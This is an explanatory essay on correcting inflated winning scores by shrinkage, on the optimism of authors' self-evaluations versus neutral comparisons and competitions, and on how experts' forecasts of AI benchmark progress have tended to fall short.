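Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate as noisy evidence and combining it with a prior estimate, meaning what we would have expected before seeing it. If true qualities and noise both follow normal curves, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta_i = \alpha x_i + (1-\alpha)\mu, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average quality we expected, $\tau$ is the standard deviation of true quality across systems, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. The formula shrinks each score toward $\mu$, keeping a fraction $\alpha$ of its distance from $\mu$. $\alpha$ is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from real differences between systems.

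Suppose the average system in a contest scores 70, and true quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 4 points. Then $\alpha = 16/(16+16) = 0.5$. If the leader scores 78, we should expect it to lose half of its 8-point advantage over the average on a new test and score about 74. If a larger test reduced the noise to 2 points, $\alpha$ would be 0.8 and we should expect 76.4.

This removes the inflation because systems that score 78 in such contests have an average true quality of 74, whether or not they win. Choosing the system with the highest corrected estimate therefore doesn't inflate that estimate.

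If all estimates are equally noisy, the correction leaves their order unchanged, and the highest estimate is still the best choice. The order can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose a funder expects the average project to score 70, and that true quality again has a standard deviation of 4. A speculative project has a forecast of 80 with a standard error of 8, and a conventional project has a forecast of 75 with a standard error of 2. The correction keeps a fifth of the speculative project's 10-point lead over the average, which lowers its forecast to 72. It keeps four fifths of the conventional project's 5-point lead, which lowers its forecast to 74. A funder who picked the highest uncorrected forecast would tend to choose projects whose quality is hard to forecast.

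### Correcting real competitions

Contest organisers rarely know $\mu$ or $\tau$ in advance, but they can estimate them from the scores. The James–Stein estimator similarly uses the spread of the scores to set how far it pulls them toward a common value. Møllersen and Holsbø tried pulling scores toward their average. They also proposed a version called "JS max", which sets the common value so that a simulated contest between the corrected classifiers would, on average, produce the top score actually observed.

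They tested both versions on their simulated contests. The best classifier's true accuracy was 90% in every row, so a perfect correction would give 90:

| Simulated classifiers | Average top score, % | Pulled toward average, % | JS max, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, independent | 91.73 | 90.00 | 91.25 |
| Unequal, independent | 91.29 | 88.75 | 90.84 |
| Equal, correlated | 91.40 | 89.99 | 90.77 |
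| Unequal, correlated | 91.01 | 88.74 | 90.48 |

JS max was too high every time, though closer than the uncorrected score. Pulling toward the average worked when the classifiers were equally good but overcorrected when they differed. In the second row, 88.75% is the average quality of all the classifiers, so the correction removed the leading classifier's entire advantage.

This looks like a problem with how Møllersen and Holsbø measured the noise, not with shrinkage itself. They probably counted real differences between classifiers as noise. In that row, the true qualities have a standard deviation of about 0.72 points and the noise about 0.58, so the formula above would keep 61% of the leader's advantage and give an estimate of about 90.3%.

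They then applied JS max to contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. In a 2024 contest to predict obesity risk, 3,558 teams did better than chance on a test of 13,840 cases, and the best scored 91.16%. JS max reduced this to 90.50%. The correction is small, but about a quarter of the teams had scored above 90.50%, so many of them may have been about as good as the winner.

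The correction was much larger in a contest to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, because fewer than 2% of the 7,687 test images showed melanomas. The winner's AUC was 0.949, and JS max reduced it to 0.899. This estimate is hard to believe, because almost two thirds of the teams scored above it. If no classifier's true AUC were above 0.899 and chance affected each score independently, no more than about half the teams should have scored above that value. The test images may have been unusually easy for everyone, but the correction is probably too strong. Møllersen and Holsbø acknowledge that it assumes independent classifiers and therefore overstates the inflation. The winner's true AUC could still be well below 0.949, because luck can change the score a lot when there are so few melanomas.

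In a contest to identify diseases of cassava plants, luck could not explain the winning score. The top team got 91.32% on about 15,000 images, the next got 90.43%, and none of the other 3,751 teams came within the winner's confidence interval. JS max would have lowered the winning score to 89.43%, but Møllersen and Holsbø warn against using it here because it handles outliers badly.

### Tuning on the test data

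A single team can produce the same kind of inflation by testing many versions of one system on the same data and keeping the best. The versions usually resemble one another, so the inflation is smaller than with the same number of independent systems. But it can be much worse if the team uses each score to design the next version.

Suppose a team tries to predict 3,000 coin flips by submitting 1,000 sets of random guesses, and learns the score of each set. The best set will get about 53% right. Now suppose the team reverses every set that scored below 50%, so that none scores below 50% on these flips, and then predicts each flip by a majority vote of the 1,000 sets. The vote will get about 68% right. On new flips it will get about 50%, because the team has learned only the answers to this test.

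An engineer who adjusts her system, checks the test score and keeps every change that raises it can unintentionally fit the system to that test, even if she never looks at the answers. A paper that reports only her final score can overstate how well the system performs, which is one reason to check authors' claims against independent tests.

The engineer can reduce this problem by tuning on one part of the data and reporting the score on another part that she uses only once. The reported score is then less precise, because splitting 3,000 cases in half raises the standard error at 90% accuracy from 0.55 to 0.77 points. Møllersen and Holsbø also describe a method for public leaderboards that releases a new score only when it is significantly better than the team's last one, so teams can't learn from small random changes.

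Contests with hidden test data prevent this kind of tuning, but picking the best of many teams still inflates the winning score. The organisers would have to test the winning entry again on fresh data to remove that inflation.

It is less clear how much tuning matters in practice. Møllersen and Holsbø discuss a study that built new test sets for two widely used image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy dropped by around 10% on the new sets, but the best methods stayed in the same order. If tuning had caused most of the drop, we might expect the most heavily tuned methods to fall furthest and the order to change. The accuracy may instead have dropped because the new images were harder.

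### When the correction fails

The shrinkage formula is only as accurate as the numbers we put into it. In the contest where the leader scored 78, the right answer was 74 because true quality and noise both had a standard deviation of 4. If we wrongly thought that true quality had a standard deviation of 8, we would estimate 76.4, which is too high, while a standard deviation of 2 would give 71.6, which is too low.

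We can often calculate the variance of the noise from the size of the test, then subtract it from the variance of the observed scores to estimate the variance of true quality. This works well with hundreds of systems but badly with five. The noise is harder to estimate for forecasts of unfinished projects, because there is no test size and we would need a record of how far similar forecasts missed.

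The average we shrink toward can also be the wrong one. If a contest has ninety student teams and ten professional ones, pulling a professional team's score toward the average of all hundred will probably make it too low. The formula also assumes a normal curve. If a field occasionally produces a system far better than the rest, a very high score is more likely to be real than that curve implies, and the formula will shrink it too much.

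The formula also can't remove an error that all the estimates share. Suppose three laboratories forecast scores of 75, 77 and 82, and optimism adds 5 points to each forecast, in addition to its random error. The average is 78, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the formula reduces the highest forecast to 80, which is still 5 points too high. A funder who knows from past projects that such forecasts tend to be 5 points too high should subtract 5 first, which gives 70, 72 and 77. Shrinking the 77 halfway toward the new average of 73 then gives 75.

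## What independent tests and competitions show about experts' claims

Correcting for luck does not remove any optimism that all the estimates share. To measure that optimism, people who did not build the systems have to test them. Researchers have mainly tested published claims that a new method beats existing ones. These claims are about tests that the method's developers have already run, but anyone who chooses a method because of its published results is using them to predict how it will do on new data. If it does worse in other people's tests, the prediction was too optimistic.

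### Authors who always win

Journals that publish new methods in computational biology often require the authors to compare their method with its rivals. Norel, Rice and Stolovitzky (2011), in *The self-assessment trap*, gave this problem its name. Researchers who need a good result to get published also have to judge their own work. In the 57 such papers they surveyed, the authors' method always came first on all or most of what the authors reported:

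| Performance measures in the paper | Papers | First on everything | First on most things |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two | 40 | 32 | 8 |
| Three or more | 17 | 7 | 10 |

Norel and colleagues think many authors report only the measures on which their method does well, sometimes without meaning to. The table fits that explanation but doesn't prove it, because a longer list also gives a method more chances to lose. A method with a 90% chance of winning on any one measure has only a 66% chance of winning on all four, if the results are independent. None of the 57 papers presented a method as good but second best, which is more telling. Many useful new methods must be second best, so either their authors arranged the comparison so that they didn't come second, or the papers were never published.

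Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, found the same pattern in papers on classifiers from seven journals. None of the 43 papers that introduced a new method concluded that it was worse than existing ones. Only about a third claimed that the new method was more accurate in general. About another third claimed similar accuracy but some other advantage, such as speed, and about a third claimed only that the method performed similarly to the others. Another 12 papers compared existing methods without introducing a new one, and five of those named no clear winner.

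The habit has continued since these surveys were done. *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI* (2025) reports that more than 80% of papers introducing a new method in that field claim that it outperforms existing ones. The study estimated the probability that each paper's ranking was due to chance. This probability was above 5% in 86% of the papers on classifying images and 53% of those on segmentation, which means outlining a structure such as a tumour. Most of the classification papers therefore lacked the evidence to rule out chance by the usual standard. This does not mean that 86% of the claims are false, since a claim with a 6% chance of being false would count toward that figure.

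We can still learn something from biased comparisons by ignoring the winner. The blog post *The self-assessment trap* (Simply Statistics, 2011) describes a conference where several speakers presented programs for matching short pieces of DNA to a genome. Every speaker's table ranked the speaker's own program first and a program called Bowtie second. The speakers could not all be right about first place, but none had a reason to favour Bowtie, so the blogger concluded that Bowtie was probably the best. Boulesteix and colleagues considered using papers this way, but warn that authors give rival methods less attention than their own and may therefore underrate all of them.

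### The same methods in other hands

Claims that a new method is better than an older one may be true, since a field that makes progress should produce better methods. To separate progress from bias, we need somebody else to compare the same two methods.

*On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods* (Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2021) did this for programs that clean up the raw data from one laboratory chip. The chip measures methylation, a chemical change to DNA, at about 450,000 places in the genome. Dozens of these programs exist, and researchers have compared them many times.

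Suppose a team introduces program B and reports that it beats the older program A. Later, another team introduces program C and tests it against both. That team wants C to win but has no stake in whether B beats A, so Buchka and colleagues count its comparison of A and B as neutral. They also count comparisons as neutral if the study introduced no program. From 27 studies, they collected every pair of programs that both the newer program's authors and at least one neutral team had compared.

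They first counted each paper as one comparison, which gave 19 pairs. They then counted each separate test within a paper, which gave 28 pairs. A tie counts as half a win:

| What they counted | Newer program won, its authors testing | Newer program won, neutral team testing |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 18 of 19 (94.7%) | 49.5 of 77 (64.3%) |
| Tests within papers | 136.5 of 164 (83.2%) | 408.5 of 667 (61.2%) |

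Neutral teams preferred the newer program 64% of the time, which suggests real progress, since they should have preferred it about half the time if newer programs were no better on average. But progress can't explain why the newer programs won 95% of the comparisons in the papers that introduced them, because both figures cover the same pairs. At the 64% rate, they would have won about 12 of those 19 comparisons instead of 18.

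The authors' win rate is lower in the second row because they published some tests that their program lost. A reader who looked at every test in a paper would therefore have got a more accurate picture than one who looked only at the overall ranking.

The 64% may overstate how much new programs improve on old ones, because the survey counted only programs that later researchers thought worth testing. If they ignored the worst ones, the survey left out many of the failures. Some of the gap between the two columns is probably selection inflation, since a program that did well by luck in its first tests is more likely to be published.

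Buchka and colleagues call their study illustrative, and it has several weaknesses. They did not search the literature systematically or judge the quality of the papers. The person who extracted the results knew which papers were neutral and expected the others to be too favourable, which could have affected how he read an unclear graph. They counted a tiny win the same as a huge one. Papers sometimes used different versions of the same program or combined it with different steps. The comparisons also overlap too much for ordinary confidence intervals, because one paper can supply many comparisons and one program can appear in many pairs. All the programs are for one kind of chip. The bias probably runs in the same direction elsewhere, but we can't assume that the gap is also 30 points.

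### Unequal effort and familiar data

Authors can favour their own method without trying to. Both Buchka and colleagues and Boulesteix and colleagues point out that researchers will look for a bug in the code if their own method gives a terrible result, but are more likely to believe such a result from a rival method.

Effort spent on settings has a similar effect. Say the engineer spends three months adjusting her system until it scores 75, then runs a rival system with its standard settings and gets 70. If the rival would have scored 74 after the same work, her comparison makes her lead look five times as large as it is. Every number she reports is correct, and she may never discover the mistake, because she has no reason to spend three months adjusting the rival.

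A method can also look better than it is when it is compared with a weak baseline. DeMasi, Kording and Recht (2017), in *Meaningless comparisons lead to false optimism in medical machine learning*, reviewed studies of algorithms that monitor people's mental wellbeing, for example from data on their phones. About 77% of the studies didn't compare their algorithm with a prediction based on how each patient usually feels. If one patient usually rates her mood at 8 out of 10 and another at 3, a program that predicts 8 and 3 every day will look accurate overall, but it can't detect when either patient is getting worse, which is what a doctor would want to know.

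Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, ran an experiment to find out which choices by a method's developers matter most. For each of two tasks, they took two methods, reproduced each team's published results, and then tested each method the way the other team had tested its own.

One task was to sort cancer patients into groups using several kinds of molecular data. The paper on one method, PINSPlus, had compared it with three rivals on 34 public data sets. The paper on another, NEMO, had compared it with nine rivals on 10 of the same cancer types. Only one rival appeared in both papers, and one team let it divide patients into at most 5 groups while the other allowed up to 15. Each team could defend its choices, but readers could not compare the two methods from the published results.

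Three of the four methods did worse when tested using the other team's procedure. Nießl and colleagues changed the data sets, competing methods and performance measures separately, and found that the data sets caused most of the drop.

This need not mean that authors hide the data on which their method fails. The PINSPlus team seems to have used nearly all the suitable data from its main source. Nießl and colleagues suggest that researchers also differ in expertise and field. A team develops a method for the kind of data it knows, and the method may really be better on that data. Its published results would then be a fair guide for people with similar data but too optimistic for everyone else.

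Four methods are too few to say how often this happens. They may also be better than average, because the researchers could use only papers with public code that still ran, and stopped looking after finding two for each job. Authors who publish working code know that others can check their results, so they may be more careful than most.

One remedy is to have people with no method of their own run the comparison. Boulesteix and colleagues set three conditions for a neutral comparison. Its main purpose must be to compare methods, not to promote a new one, its authors must be reasonably neutral, and they must choose the data, methods and performance measures for good reasons. The neutrality of someone who published a competing method six months ago would be doubtful. Even a neutral comparison can mislead if it is small. The median paper in their survey used only five data sets, and methods'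 performance varies so much between data sets that two fair comparisons can have different winners.

### Contests that take the test out of the authors' hands

A contest is a stronger test than a neutral comparison because developers run their own methods. They have an incentive to find bugs and choose good settings, so nobody can blame a poor result on a rival's misuse of the method. But they have no say in the data, the scoring or the choice of rivals.

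DREAM (Dialogue for Reverse Engineering Assessments and Methods) is a series of such contests in biology. *Towards a Rigorous Assessment of Systems Biology Models* (Prill, Marbach and colleagues, 2010) describes its third round. Laboratories donated unpublished measurements. The organisers gave the teams part of the data and asked them to predict the rest, then scored the predictions without knowing who had made them or how. They borrowed this format from CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein shapes that laboratories have measured but not yet revealed.

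In one task, teams saw measurements of four unnamed proteins and a diagram with seven types of molecule, and had to work out which type each protein was. There are 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 = 840 possible answers. A random guess has a 1 in 840 chance of getting all four right, a 45% chance of getting at least one right, and an 11% chance of getting at least two right. Getting two of the four right is weak evidence of skill, especially if it is the best result of many teams.

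In a harder task, teams predicted how much of various proteins cells would produce after different treatments. The organisers had to build their own standard of random performance, so they made 100,000 sets of fake predictions by replacing each missing value with one measured for the same protein under another treatment. They then checked whether each team had beaten these. This standard is fairer than pure guessing because anyone who looked at the data could see roughly what values each protein takes.

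Forty teams entered the four tasks. A handful did clearly better than chance, but most did no better than random predictions. In the survey by Norel and colleagues, all 57 author teams had ranked their own method at or near the top. The two results are not directly comparable, because the contest did not test those 57 methods, which may have been better than the typical entry. Still, the contest shows that a typical entry can do poorly on a test its developers did not set, and Prill and colleagues warn that a developer's own tests can create "a false sense of security".

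Combining several teams' predictions, including weak ones, has sometimes given better results than any single method. The winning score in a contest can therefore understate achievable performance, because a combined system that nobody entered might have scored higher.

*About DREAM*, DREAM Challenges' description of its own work, calls contests a successful resolution of the self-assessment trap. That is fair about who controls the test, but organisers have to choose a task they can score, and it may not be the one people care about. Nobody knows the complete network of interactions among the genes in a real cell, so for one task the DREAM organisers used simulated cells, whose networks they knew. A team that did well on the simulation could still do badly on real cells.

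### Eighty competitions in medical imaging

Eisenmann, Reinke and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the winner the best?*, studied all 80 competitions attached to two biomedical imaging conferences in 2021. In 54 responses, the organisers reported that 43% of the winning algorithms beat the existing state of the art. They reported substantial progress in 47% of competitions and minor progress in 32%, but considered the underlying problem solved in only 11%.

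The 43% is much lower than the share of papers that claim an improvement, even though these entries were the best in their competitions. One reason is that an entry must outperform the best existing method to beat the state of the art, while researchers can choose which methods to compare against in a paper. Selection inflation may also make the published state of the art too high.

These are the organisers' opinions, which nobody checked independently. People who have spent a year running a competition may want to believe that it advanced the field. They may also apply different standards when they call a problem solved. The study is more useful as evidence of the gap between a good score and a useful system.

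Some competition organisers complained that their performance measures did not reflect what doctors need. An algorithm might label individual pixels well but do badly at finding separate objects. Suppose a scan shows one tumour covering 9,500 pixels and five small ones of 100 pixels each. An algorithm that finds only the large tumour misses five of the six, but its developers could truthfully report that it gets 95% of the tumour pixels right.

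Algorithms also often failed on unfamiliar data. In one competition designed to imitate real use, they did not work properly at 3 of the 21 hospitals and other institutions that tested them. A developer with data from only a few hospitals could easily have missed these failures.

Rankings can also exaggerate differences. Several organisers said that most entries performed about equally well, in some cases differing only in the fourth decimal place. The fifth-placed system may then be as good as the first, so winning is very weak evidence that a system is better.

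However, competition results can make a technology look worse than it is. Eisenmann and colleagues analysed survey answers from 249 lead developers, who had spent a median of 80 working hours on their methods. Almost a third said they had not had enough time, and most of those wanted several more weeks. Some might have scored higher with more time.

The survey also shows that some developers knew little about their own system's performance before the organisers scored it. About half had checked it on a single split of the data, and 6% had not checked it at all. A single test gives only a rough idea of a system's true quality, even to a developer who is honest with herself.

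### Competitors' forecasts of their own results

We can learn what a team expected from a forecast it made before the contest, but not from its score. *Forecasts of Relative Performance in Tournaments* (Park and Santos-Pinto, 2007) reports such forecasts, collected at two poker tournaments in California and a chess tournament in Portugal.

Before play began, the researchers asked poker players what percentage of the field would go out before them, and asked chess players for a similar forecast of their rank. A player who says 70 expects to finish ahead of 70% of the field. If she finishes ahead of only 60%, her signed error is +10 percentiles. They paid players for forecasts within about five percentiles of the result.

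| Tournament | Players | Average signed error, percentiles | Average error ignoring sign, percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter poker | 122 | +10.0 | 29.7 |
| Spring poker | 116 | +7.1 | 31.3 |
| Chess | 60 | +7.0 | 17.0 |

All three groups were too optimistic on average. The last column shows that the poker players were also very inaccurate. Final ranks run evenly from 0 to 100, so a player who always answered 50 would miss by about 25 percentiles on average, and the poker players missed by more than that. Their forecasts were almost useless for predicting who would finish where, which makes sense in a game where luck matters so much. The chess players' forecasts were much better, though still too high.

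Most players in every tournament expected to finish in the top half, but this alone does not prove bias. In a tournament of 100 players, 60 could each correctly believe they had a 55% chance of finishing there if the other 40 each had a 42.5% chance. On average, 33 of the 60 and 17 of the 40 would then finish in the top half.

The average signed error is better evidence, because those 100 players' errors should cancel out if each one forecasts her average rank. But players may not have done so, because the researchers paid only for forecasts that were nearly right. A player who expected either to win or to go out early had the best chance of being paid if she named one of those two results rather than her average rank. Park and Santos-Pinto show that their payment rule encourages honest forecasts when a player's expectations are symmetric, but it could distort forecasts when expectations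 are lopsided, which might account for some of the bias.

They also offered the spring poker players a choice between $2 for certain and various bets on their own rank. The riskiest bet paid $20 for finishing in the top tenth. Of the 140 players who answered, 48 chose it, and 6 of them won. Their choice doesn't necessarily show overconfidence, because a one-in-ten chance of $20 is worth $2 on average, the same as the certain payment. Some of these poker players may simply have liked to gamble.

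Chess players with higher ratings made smaller forecasting errors, even after the researchers accounted for tournament experience. A common explanation is that weak players lack the skill to recognise how weak they are. The group's optimism could also explain the pattern. If every player forecast a finish at the 57th percentile, a player who finished at the 10th would be wrong by 47 percentiles and one who finished at the 90th by only 33. In other research that Park and Santos-Pinto mention, low performers were more accurate than high performers on difficult tasks, where people tend to underrate themselves. This fits the second explanation better.

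### Forgetting the rivals

A competitor can judge her own ability correctly and still overestimate her rank if she forgets who else will enter. The economists Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo called this reference-group neglect. An engineer whose system is better than most in use may expect to finish near the top of a contest, even though few teams with ordinary systems will enter. In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, people decided whether to enter a market in which earnings depended on rank. More entered when skill determined rank than when chance did. The number rose further when people had volunteered knowing that skill would affect their earnings, even though they should have expected stronger rivals.

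The chess players had less excuse for this mistake, because chess has a rating system that measures players' strength from their past games, and the organisers had posted everyone's rating at the entrance. Players were good at estimating what share of the field had a lower rating than theirs. But the researchers could predict the results better by combining each player's forecast with her own estimate of that share than by using the forecast alone, so the players had not made full use of what they knew. Park and Santos-Pinto take this as evidence against reference-group neglect, because the players knew how strong their rivals were. The mistake is also much like the planning fallacy, in which people remember their record but don't apply it.

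Contests also attract people who overrate themselves. If two engineers have equally good systems, the one who thinks more highly of her own is more likely to enter. Entrants will then be too optimistic on average even if the profession as a whole is not, so a bias measured among competitors may overstate the bias in their field.

Moore and Small (2007) suggest that people can misjudge their rank without being biased. People usually know more about their own performance than about anyone else's, so when they do unusually well or badly, they can reasonably guess that others will be closer to normal.

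Suppose teams in past contests scored 70 on average, and the engineer's system scores 90 when she practises for this year's task. Her system may be excellent, or the task may be easy. If she attributes half of the difference to each, she will expect her rivals to score about 80. But if the task is easy and every team is scoring 90 in practice, every team will expect to beat the others by 10 points. On a hard task, every team might score 50 in practice, expect its rivals to score 60, and so expect to lose.

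Other experiments also suggest that people don't always overrate themselves against others. Park and Santos-Pinto describe a version of the market game in which more people entered when an easy test decided the ranks than when chance did, but fewer entered when the test was hard. They also describe 12 laboratory sessions run by other researchers. People overestimated their rank in three sessions, underestimated it in two and showed no clear bias in seven.

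Missing information about rivals explains the chess results less well. If it caused the error, the error should be smaller among the chess players, who could all read their rivals' ratings on the wall. Yet their bias of 7.0 percentiles was almost the same as that of the poker players in the spring tournament, who had no list of ratings.

An engineering team can overestimate its system's score while underestimating its rank. On a hard new task, a team might expect to score 55 and its rivals to score 62. If every team then scores 50, the team was five points too optimistic about its own system, yet it expected to finish below average and finished exactly average. Asking a team whether it will win is therefore a poor way to find out whether it overrates its system.

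There is still little direct evidence on engineers' forecasts in contests. Poker and chess players were forecasting their ranks in games they had played many times, not a system's score on a new problem. They also get clearer feedback than most professionals do. Scientific American's *Picture Imperfect* gives a typical correlation between people's views of their performance and their actual performance of 0.47 in athletics, where coaches constantly correct them, but only about 0.20 for complex tasks at work. These correlations don't show whether people overestimate their performance, but they suggest that engineers may know less about how well they are doing than athletes do.

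Contest organisers could fill this gap with little effort by asking each team what score it expects. Eisenmann and colleagues surveyed developers before the developers learned their final rank, and a similar survey could include this question. Organisers could also ask it in robotics contests such as the DARPA Grand Challenge, in which driverless vehicles raced across the desert in 2004 and 2005. They would need sealed forecasts from every team, including those that drop out, because the teams that never reach the start may be the ones that fall furthest short of their forecasts.

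## Why forecasts of a field's best result often err the other way

An engineer can overrate her own system and still underrate the winner, because the winner is the best of many systems. Suppose 50 teams enter her contest, and their systems' true scores follow a normal curve with an average of 70 and a standard deviation of 5 points. The best of 50 draws from a normal curve averages 2.25 standard deviations above the mean, so we should expect the best system to score

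$$70 + 2.25 \times 5 \approx 81$$

With these hypothetical numbers, the engineer's guess of 75 would be too high for a typical team and too low for the winner.

These 50 systems differ in true quality, and the best one would score about 81 again on a new test, so its lead here isn't selection inflation. If the test also had noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, luck would raise the published winning score to about 84 on average.

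The size of the lead depends on how many teams compete and how much they differ:

| Teams | Expected best score if teams differ by 5 points (standard deviation) | If they differ by 2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.7 | 73.1 |
| 50 | 81.2 | 74.5 |
| 500 | 85.2 | 76.1 |

Teams that copy one another's methods will get similar scores, so the winner will score only a little more than a typical team. In such a contest among 50 teams, a forecast of 75 for the winning score would be about right.

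The same reasoning applies to dates, because a field reaches a milestone when its first team does. Suppose 50 teams will need ten years on average to build a certain robot, with a standard deviation of two years. The first team should finish after about five and a half years. If every team expects to need eight years, that forecast is two years too early for the average team but about two and a half years too late for the field.

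### Bigger budgets and new methods

Achievable performance depends on resources, so a forecaster who assumes that next year's budgets will match this year's will usually predict too low a score in a field where spending is growing. Some indirect evidence suggests that forecasters have underestimated the money available for AI. In the AI Digest survey that Epoch AI helped to analyse, the median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. This evidence is indirect because revenue helps to pay for research but doesn't measure spending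 on it.

Forecasts that extend an old trend can also be too low when a new method appears. From late 2024, AI companies released "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. On Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines results from many tests, the best reasoning model scored 136.6 in September 2024 and 150.0 in August 2025, a gain of about 13 points in eleven months. Models without this method gained only 6 points a year. A forecaster who extended the older trend would have expected less than half of the reasoning models' gain.

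Forecasters can also underestimate progress by assuming that a score will keep rising by the same number of percentage points. If a score of 2% doubles every six months, it will reach 32% in two years. A forecaster who sees the first doubling and adds two points every six months will expect 10%. Scores can't keep doubling as they approach 100%, so a forecaster who assumes they will is more likely to guess too high when scores are already high.

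### A contest that beat the published record

In practice, teams' results can differ very widely. *Analysis of the first Genetic Engineering Attribution Challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest to identify which laboratory had designed a piece of engineered DNA. Software can learn to do this by recognising the many small choices that designers make. The contest used 81,833 plasmids (small loops of DNA) from 3,751 laboratories. Competitors received some of the plasmids with the laboratories' names and had to identify the source of the rest.

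The best earlier machine learning system had identified the right laboratory about 70% of the time. Only 40 of the 299 teams that entered beat that record, but the best reached 81.9%, more than 11 points above it. A forecaster who knew the typical team's result in advance would have had little idea that the record would rise by so much.

The organisers ranked teams by how often the right laboratory was among the system's ten best guesses, an easier measure on which the winner scored 94.9%, up from about 85%. They based the final ranking on plasmids kept off the public leaderboard. Luck probably explains little of the 11-point gap, since 39 other teams partly closed it.

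However, the jump looks smaller when compared with a method that didn't use machine learning, which had already reported 76% accuracy. The best team beat that result, the previous best of any kind, by about six points. The record a forecaster starts from can therefore matter as much as how much progress she expects.

Effort and variety both seem to have helped. The top tenth of teams submitted an average of 49 sets of predictions each, and the rest about nine. Three of the four prizewinners used a type of neural network that the previous record holder had not used. The fourth used no neural network and needed less than an hour of ordinary computing time, while similarly accurate systems needed more than 40 hours on specialised chips. When Crook and colleagues combined the winning systems, accuracy rose further, to 83.1%.

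The contest shows how quickly a record can fall when hundreds of teams start work on a problem that only a few had tried before. Nobody seems to have recorded a forecast of the winning score beforehand, so we can't tell from this case whether experts would have guessed too low.

### Forecasts of AI tests

AI has more recorded forecasts than most technical fields. In 2019 the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023.

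He looked at where the true value fell within each forecast's range of possibilities. If forecasts are unbiased, true values should be spread evenly across these ranges. They were spread evenly when he pooled all the questions, but because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, as the engineer's +5 and −6 nearly do. The true values for AI tests tended to be higher than forecast, while those for computing power and the number of research papers tended to be lower. Forecasts of economic indicators, such as the value of technology companies, were slightly too high, though this could be due to chance.

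Prieto warns that nobody had thoroughly checked his results, and he doubts that some of the questions measured AI progress. One was about the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another was about the number of papers published in six months, which may depend on when conferences take place. The forecasts also scored worse than Metaculus forecasts usually do, despite prize money, and only about 70% of them beat a forecast that treated every value in the range as equally likely.

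A separate tournament in 2022 brought together 169 experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities they gave to four AI results that later happened:

| Result | Experts on the subject | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
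| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

AI did better than expected in all four cases. These are weaker evidence than four independent cases would be, because all the results came from the same advance in language models. Someone who underestimated that advance would have guessed too low each time.

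The researcher Jacob Steinhardt found the same thing on one of these tests in an earlier experiment, which tracked forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, where results fell at the extreme high end of what the forecasters had thought possible.

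### The 2025 and 2026 panels

The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that answers new questions every month. In late 2025 it asked the panel to forecast the best score any AI would get on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* gives the median expert's forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems.

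A reader pointed out in a comment that this set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. A system that solves 14% of such problems on average has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If companies tested five such systems and their luck was independent, the chance that at least one would score that high is about 22%. The result is weaker evidence of the model's ability than it looks, but the panel had to predict the highest score, which luck can raise. The institute says the final answer can't be lower than 33%, so the median forecast for 2026 was too low.

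Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives an even higher figure of 53% for the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2025, perhaps from a different set of problems. Todd, a writer on AI who sat on the panel, also compares its forecasts with results on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. He had expected AI to score 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most panellists expected. The best score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

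In spring 2026, the panel also forecast the length of the longest software tasks that an AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. METR measures this length by how long the task takes a skilled person. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median forecast was 3 hours among the public, 3.4 among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model. The experts' forecast could still turn out right, but only if progress nearly stops for the rest of the year.

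In other work from the panel, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. Good Judgment, a company that employs superforecasters, quotes this figure in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* but argues that the institute's summary misrepresents the full report. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, an analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI had matched superforecasters, and an AI won a seasonal Metaculus contest for the first time that September. The 2028 estimate now looks late, although matching superforecasters is not the same as beating them.

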